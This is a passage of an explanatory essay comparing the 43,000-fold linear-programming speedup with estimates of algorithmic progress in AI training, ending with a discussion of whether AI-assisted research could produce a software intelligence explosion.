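First-order methods avoid those systems. The best known is PDLP, which researchers at Google introduced in 2021. It repeatedly makes small adjustments to a production plan and a set of resource prices. In the pump factory it might start with no production and prices of zero. A pump then appears to earn 5 and a compressor 4, so with a step size of 0.1 the plan becomes 0.5 pumps and 0.4 compressors. Production keeps rising until the plan needs more labour or steel than the factory has. The price of the scarce resource then rises, which lowers the apparent profit on the products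 that use it. With suitable step sizes, the plan and the prices approach 3 pumps, 1.5 compressors, $750 for a day of labour and $500 for a tonne of steel.

Each step needs little more than multiplying the table of coefficients by a list of numbers, which a GPU does very quickly. However, the method may need a great many steps, and its answers are approximate. Huang and colleagues report that cuPDLP-C, a GPU solver of this kind, achieved a top ranking on Mittelmann's LP benchmark, but that GPU solvers generally work to tolerances of around 0.0001. For the factory's 24 days of labour, an error of that size is about one minute, which would not matter. But a solver that needs an exact corner, as in branch-and-bound, still has to run crossover afterwards, which is essentially a simplex computation and gains little from a GPU.

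The ranking cannot simply extend the series of 3,300 and 9. The GPU solver ran on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, while Huang and colleagues list an Intel desktop processor for the conventional LP tests. A looser tolerance also makes a problem quicker to solve.

Even with equal tolerances, splitting the gain between algorithm and hardware would be difficult. Suppose simplex takes 100 seconds on an ordinary processor, and a first-order method takes 400 seconds on the same processor but 5 seconds on a GPU. The total speedup is 20. Changing the algorithm first gives an algorithmic factor of 1/4, which is a slowdown, and a hardware factor of 80. Changing the hardware first would require timing simplex on the GPU, where it might take more than 100 seconds. The hardware factor would then be below 1 and the algorithmic factor above 20.

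## What the figure shows about algorithms in general and AI

### Kurzweil's argument

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed a prediction by the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil expected superhuman AI to bring about a "singularity", a period of extremely rapid change, by 2045. Allen and Greaves objected that this would take new software as well as faster computers. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they thought programmers would need a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or something equivalent built from scratch. They thought understanding the brain by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science.

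Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011). He quoted PCAST's sidebar as evidence that software also improves exponentially. On Grötschel's problem, software had improved more than hardware. If AI software improved the same way, it would not hold AI back. He used the example again in his 2012 book *How to Create a Mind*.

In an online discussion, one critic objected that PCAST had written about many areas and Kurzweil had cited the one with the greatest speedup. Another commenter agreed that the case was unrepresentative, since sorting has not become 43,000 times faster since the 1960s. But he would not call linear programming narrow, because every industry uses it and much of today's wealth depends on it. Both can be right, since an algorithm's economic value is weak evidence of how typical its speedup is.

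The example also doesn't address Allen's main point. He was asking about software that nobody yet knew how to write, whereas CPLEX 1.0 could already solve the planning problem, given a month.

### Two surveys of other algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) covers logic solvers, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. For the sidebar's planning problem, the figure is about 150%, measured in powers of ten.

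Grace found the planning example in a lecture Grötschel gave at the University of Washington in January 2009, and judged it "very likely chosen to exhibit large speedups". Her data on logic solvers show how much such choices matter. In competitions, solvers improved by 5% to 15% a year, but surveys that used problems picked afterwards showed much faster progress. Some of her other data had the same weakness, such as the physics figures, which came from a report arguing for more simulation research. The range of 50% to 100% may therefore be too high for algorithms in general.

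In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Sherry and Thompson criticised PCAST for drawing a broad conclusion from "just a single example", linear solvers. They searched 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers and found 113 algorithm families, or groups of algorithms that solve the same problem. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement if it needed fewer operations for the worst possible input, as inputs grow large.

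One family finds the stretch of a list of numbers that has the largest sum. The original method of 1977 takes about n³ operations for a list of n numbers, and a method from 1982 takes about n. For 1,000 numbers the newer method needs a million times fewer operations, and for a million numbers it needs a trillion times fewer. The measured progress of a family therefore depends on the size of the problem:

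| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. PCAST's phrase "in many areas" is defensible for large problems, but most algorithms did not outpace hardware at any of these three sizes.

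This measure would count the 43,500-fold speedup as no improvement. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty showed that the simplex method can, in the worst case, take a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. This was true of both the 1988 and 2003 versions, and Sherry and Thompson count a change from one exponential method to another as zero. They also exclude most special cases, such as tables that consist mainly of zeros, where sparse linear algebra saves time. Their measure would, however, count Leonid Khachiyan's 1979 ellipsoid method as an enormous improvement because it avoids exponential growth, even though it was never competitive with simplex in practice.

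To check whether ignoring constant factors distorted their results, Sherry and Thompson counted the steps in published outlines of the algorithms and found nearly the same improvements. But such outlines leave out most of the engineering inside a solver. Their survey also covers only algorithms that give exact answers, so it provides little evidence about speech recognition or language models.

### How researchers measure training efficiency

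The closest AI counterpart to an algorithmic speedup is a gain in training efficiency. Researchers measure this gain by comparing how much compute, counted in arithmetic operations, an older and a newer method need to reach the same level of performance.

Suppose a 2022 method needs 1,000 units of compute to reach a score of 60% on some test, and a 2024 method needs 100. Efficiency has grown 10-fold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. If the developer also uses 25 times as much compute in 2024 as in 2022, the new model is as good as one trained by the old method with 250 times the 2022 compute. Researchers call the product of efficiency and compute "effective compute".

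Counting operations instead of seconds removes chip speed from the comparison. It also leaves out some of the engineering that made CPLEX faster, because a program that carries out the same operations in half the time has the same count.

Early estimates of algorithmic progress in AI came from image recognition. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold by 2019. In 2022 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated that better algorithms halved the compute required every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

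In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published language models. They attributed to algorithms the improvement over time that larger models and more training text could not explain. They estimated that algorithms improved about 3-fold a year, with a 95% interval later widened to 1.5–64. The method assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could bias the estimate by nearly a factor of ten.

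### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced these gains. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The separate gains multiplied to a factor of 21.7, but all the improvements together gave only 7.9. Multiplying Bixby's gains between CPLEX versions may similarly overstate the total.

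The biggest gain came from replacing the LSTM, a network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. This gain grew with the amount of training. The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of performance and 29 times more efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to the training budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues arrived at these factors:

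| Source of the gain, 2012–2023 | Factor |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 |
| Other improvements | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in powers of ten. The total gain is about 6.5 times smaller than the factor of 22,000 taken from Ho's 2024 study.

An invented example shows how one invention can look like steady progress. Suppose each new level of quality takes 10 times more compute with an old method but only 5 times more with a new one:

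| Quality level | Old method | New method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 125 | 8 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 625 | 16 |

A company that moves up one level a year will measure efficiency doubling every year, even though nobody has invented anything since the first year. The measured gain depends just as much on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that one series of modern models gains 63% a year compared with LSTMs, but nothing compared with ordinary Transformers.

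Similarly, very large linear-programming models gained far more than average ones. In both fields, the biggest speedups come from testing an old method on a task that nobody would have given it at the time. The planning model was far too big for 1988, and nobody in 2012 had the budget to train an LSTM at 2023 scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that AI algorithms may have gained only about 20-fold at small budgets, less than the 32-fold gain from Moore's law over ten years.

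The evidence for the pattern is weaker in AI. Bixby waited a month for the old program to finish, but nobody has trained an LSTM with a 2023 budget, so the factor of 352 is an extrapolation over about five powers of ten. Some gains also don't grow with scale. Careful selection of training text may even help small models more, because large ones have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

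### Recent estimates

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, measured the effects of training text and model design separately. They trained small models on combinations of seven designs and seven public text collections, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. Better text raised efficiency 12-fold, and better designs raised it 3.7-fold. The joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, well below the 44-fold from multiplying the two separate gains. They used tests suited to small models and noted that tests of coding or problem-solving would give very different numbers.

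Other researchers work from published models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the scores from many tests on a common scale and estimates a gain of about 6-fold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, and gives 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025. A commenter on the forum version of that paper objected that the result depends mainly on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. According to the commenter, their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor looks efficient by comparison.

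Short intervals can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 appeared about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, the gain would be 5¹²-fold, or about 244 million-fold. Ho used this example in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review of the evidence that also criticises his earlier work. His best guess for the gain was 10-fold a year, including post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's behaviour and reasoning.

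| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | statistical model | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | sensitive to the extrapolation |
| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | small experiments | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65, at small scale only |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | statistical model | 6 | 2–50 (95%, across model families) |
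| MIRI, 2023–2025 | trend lines through efficient models | 16–60 | 2–200 (80%, around a guess of 20) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | judgement | 10 | 2–50 (80%) |

The experiments give lower figures than the studies of published models, partly because they leave out post-training and the effects of large scale. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates of algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, the compute needed for a dangerous model would fall 27-fold at the lower rate and 216,000-fold at the higher one.

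### Where the comparison with linear programming fails

Running time is enough to compare LP solvers, because the right answer is fixed. AI progress partly means better output, so researchers must choose a test and a score before they can measure a speedup. Developers can tune their models to popular tests, and older methods may be unable to match some newer abilities at any realistic budget.

The fairest AI equivalent of Bixby's test is probably the NanoGPT speedrun, which Gundlach analysed in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on the same eight chips. Like Bixby's test, the contest measures time on fixed hardware, but it doesn't test large models, and contestants optimise for that one target.

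Data also plays a different role in AI. A company's demand and costs are part of its planning problem, so a solver that changed them would be solving a different problem. In AI the training text is part of the method, so "algorithmic progress" includes improvements to the text that have little to do with algorithms. It can also include gains from using other models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself.

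Hardware growth also means something different in AI. The sidebar's factor of 1,000 compares one processor with another, whereas training compute grows mainly because companies buy more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of almost $40 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Between two quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's AI chips, rose about 65% in number and doubled in computing power, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The average chip therefore became about 1.2 times as powerful, and the increase in the number of chips accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. A comparison of algorithms with total compute is thus largely a comparison with budgets, and it provides little evidence about Moore's law.

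### Can AI speed up its own progress through software alone?

Some researchers expect a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI software, become better researchers as a result, and so speed up progress even with a fixed stock of chips. Their argument depends on both how fast software improves and how much research effort the improvement takes, while Kurzweil's depended only on the speed.

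Models of the feedback loop use a number r for the returns to research, where doubling the total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress fades. If total effort grows 4-fold while efficiency grows 10-fold, r is about 1.7. But if a factor of 5 in that gain came from training existing methods at larger scale, research contributed only a factor of 2 and r is 0.5, so the same measured speedup can be consistent with either accelerating or fading progress.

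The figure of 43,000 cannot settle the matter because it comes with no record of the programmers' time or experiments. Grace found this problem in most fields, since inputs are harder to measure than results. LP also gives reason to doubt that r stays constant. If the total work on LP software tripled between 1988 and 2004, which is only a guess, the average speedup of 3,300 implies an r of about 7. Bixby saw no significant gain over the next decade, which would put r near zero.

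Those who think an explosion likely can point out that earlier calculations assumed efficiency gains of 3-fold a year. If the gains are 10-fold, the estimates of r rise several-fold. Automated researchers may also be well suited to finding better text, because they could test many collections on small models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an explosion but not stop it.

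The main counterargument is that many gains depend on scale. If the best inventions help only in large training runs, a fixed stock of chips limits both their benefits and researchers' ability to discover them. Epoch AI cites an OpenAI researcher's remark that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. The planning model fits this argument because few computers in 1988 had enough memory to hold it, so programmers could hardly have tested improvements on it. Phil Trammell, whose July 2026 report appears in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, argued that the difficulty of dividing and recombining work could also slow progress, even with millions of virtual researchers. Ho thought an explosion less likely after his review, but still put the chance of 100,000-fold software progress in a single year at about 15%.

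More direct evidence came in November 2026 from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI, ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, and found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding supports the first half of the feedback loop, in which AI speeds up research. It does not show whether the loop would continue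 with a fixed stock of chips, because Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year.
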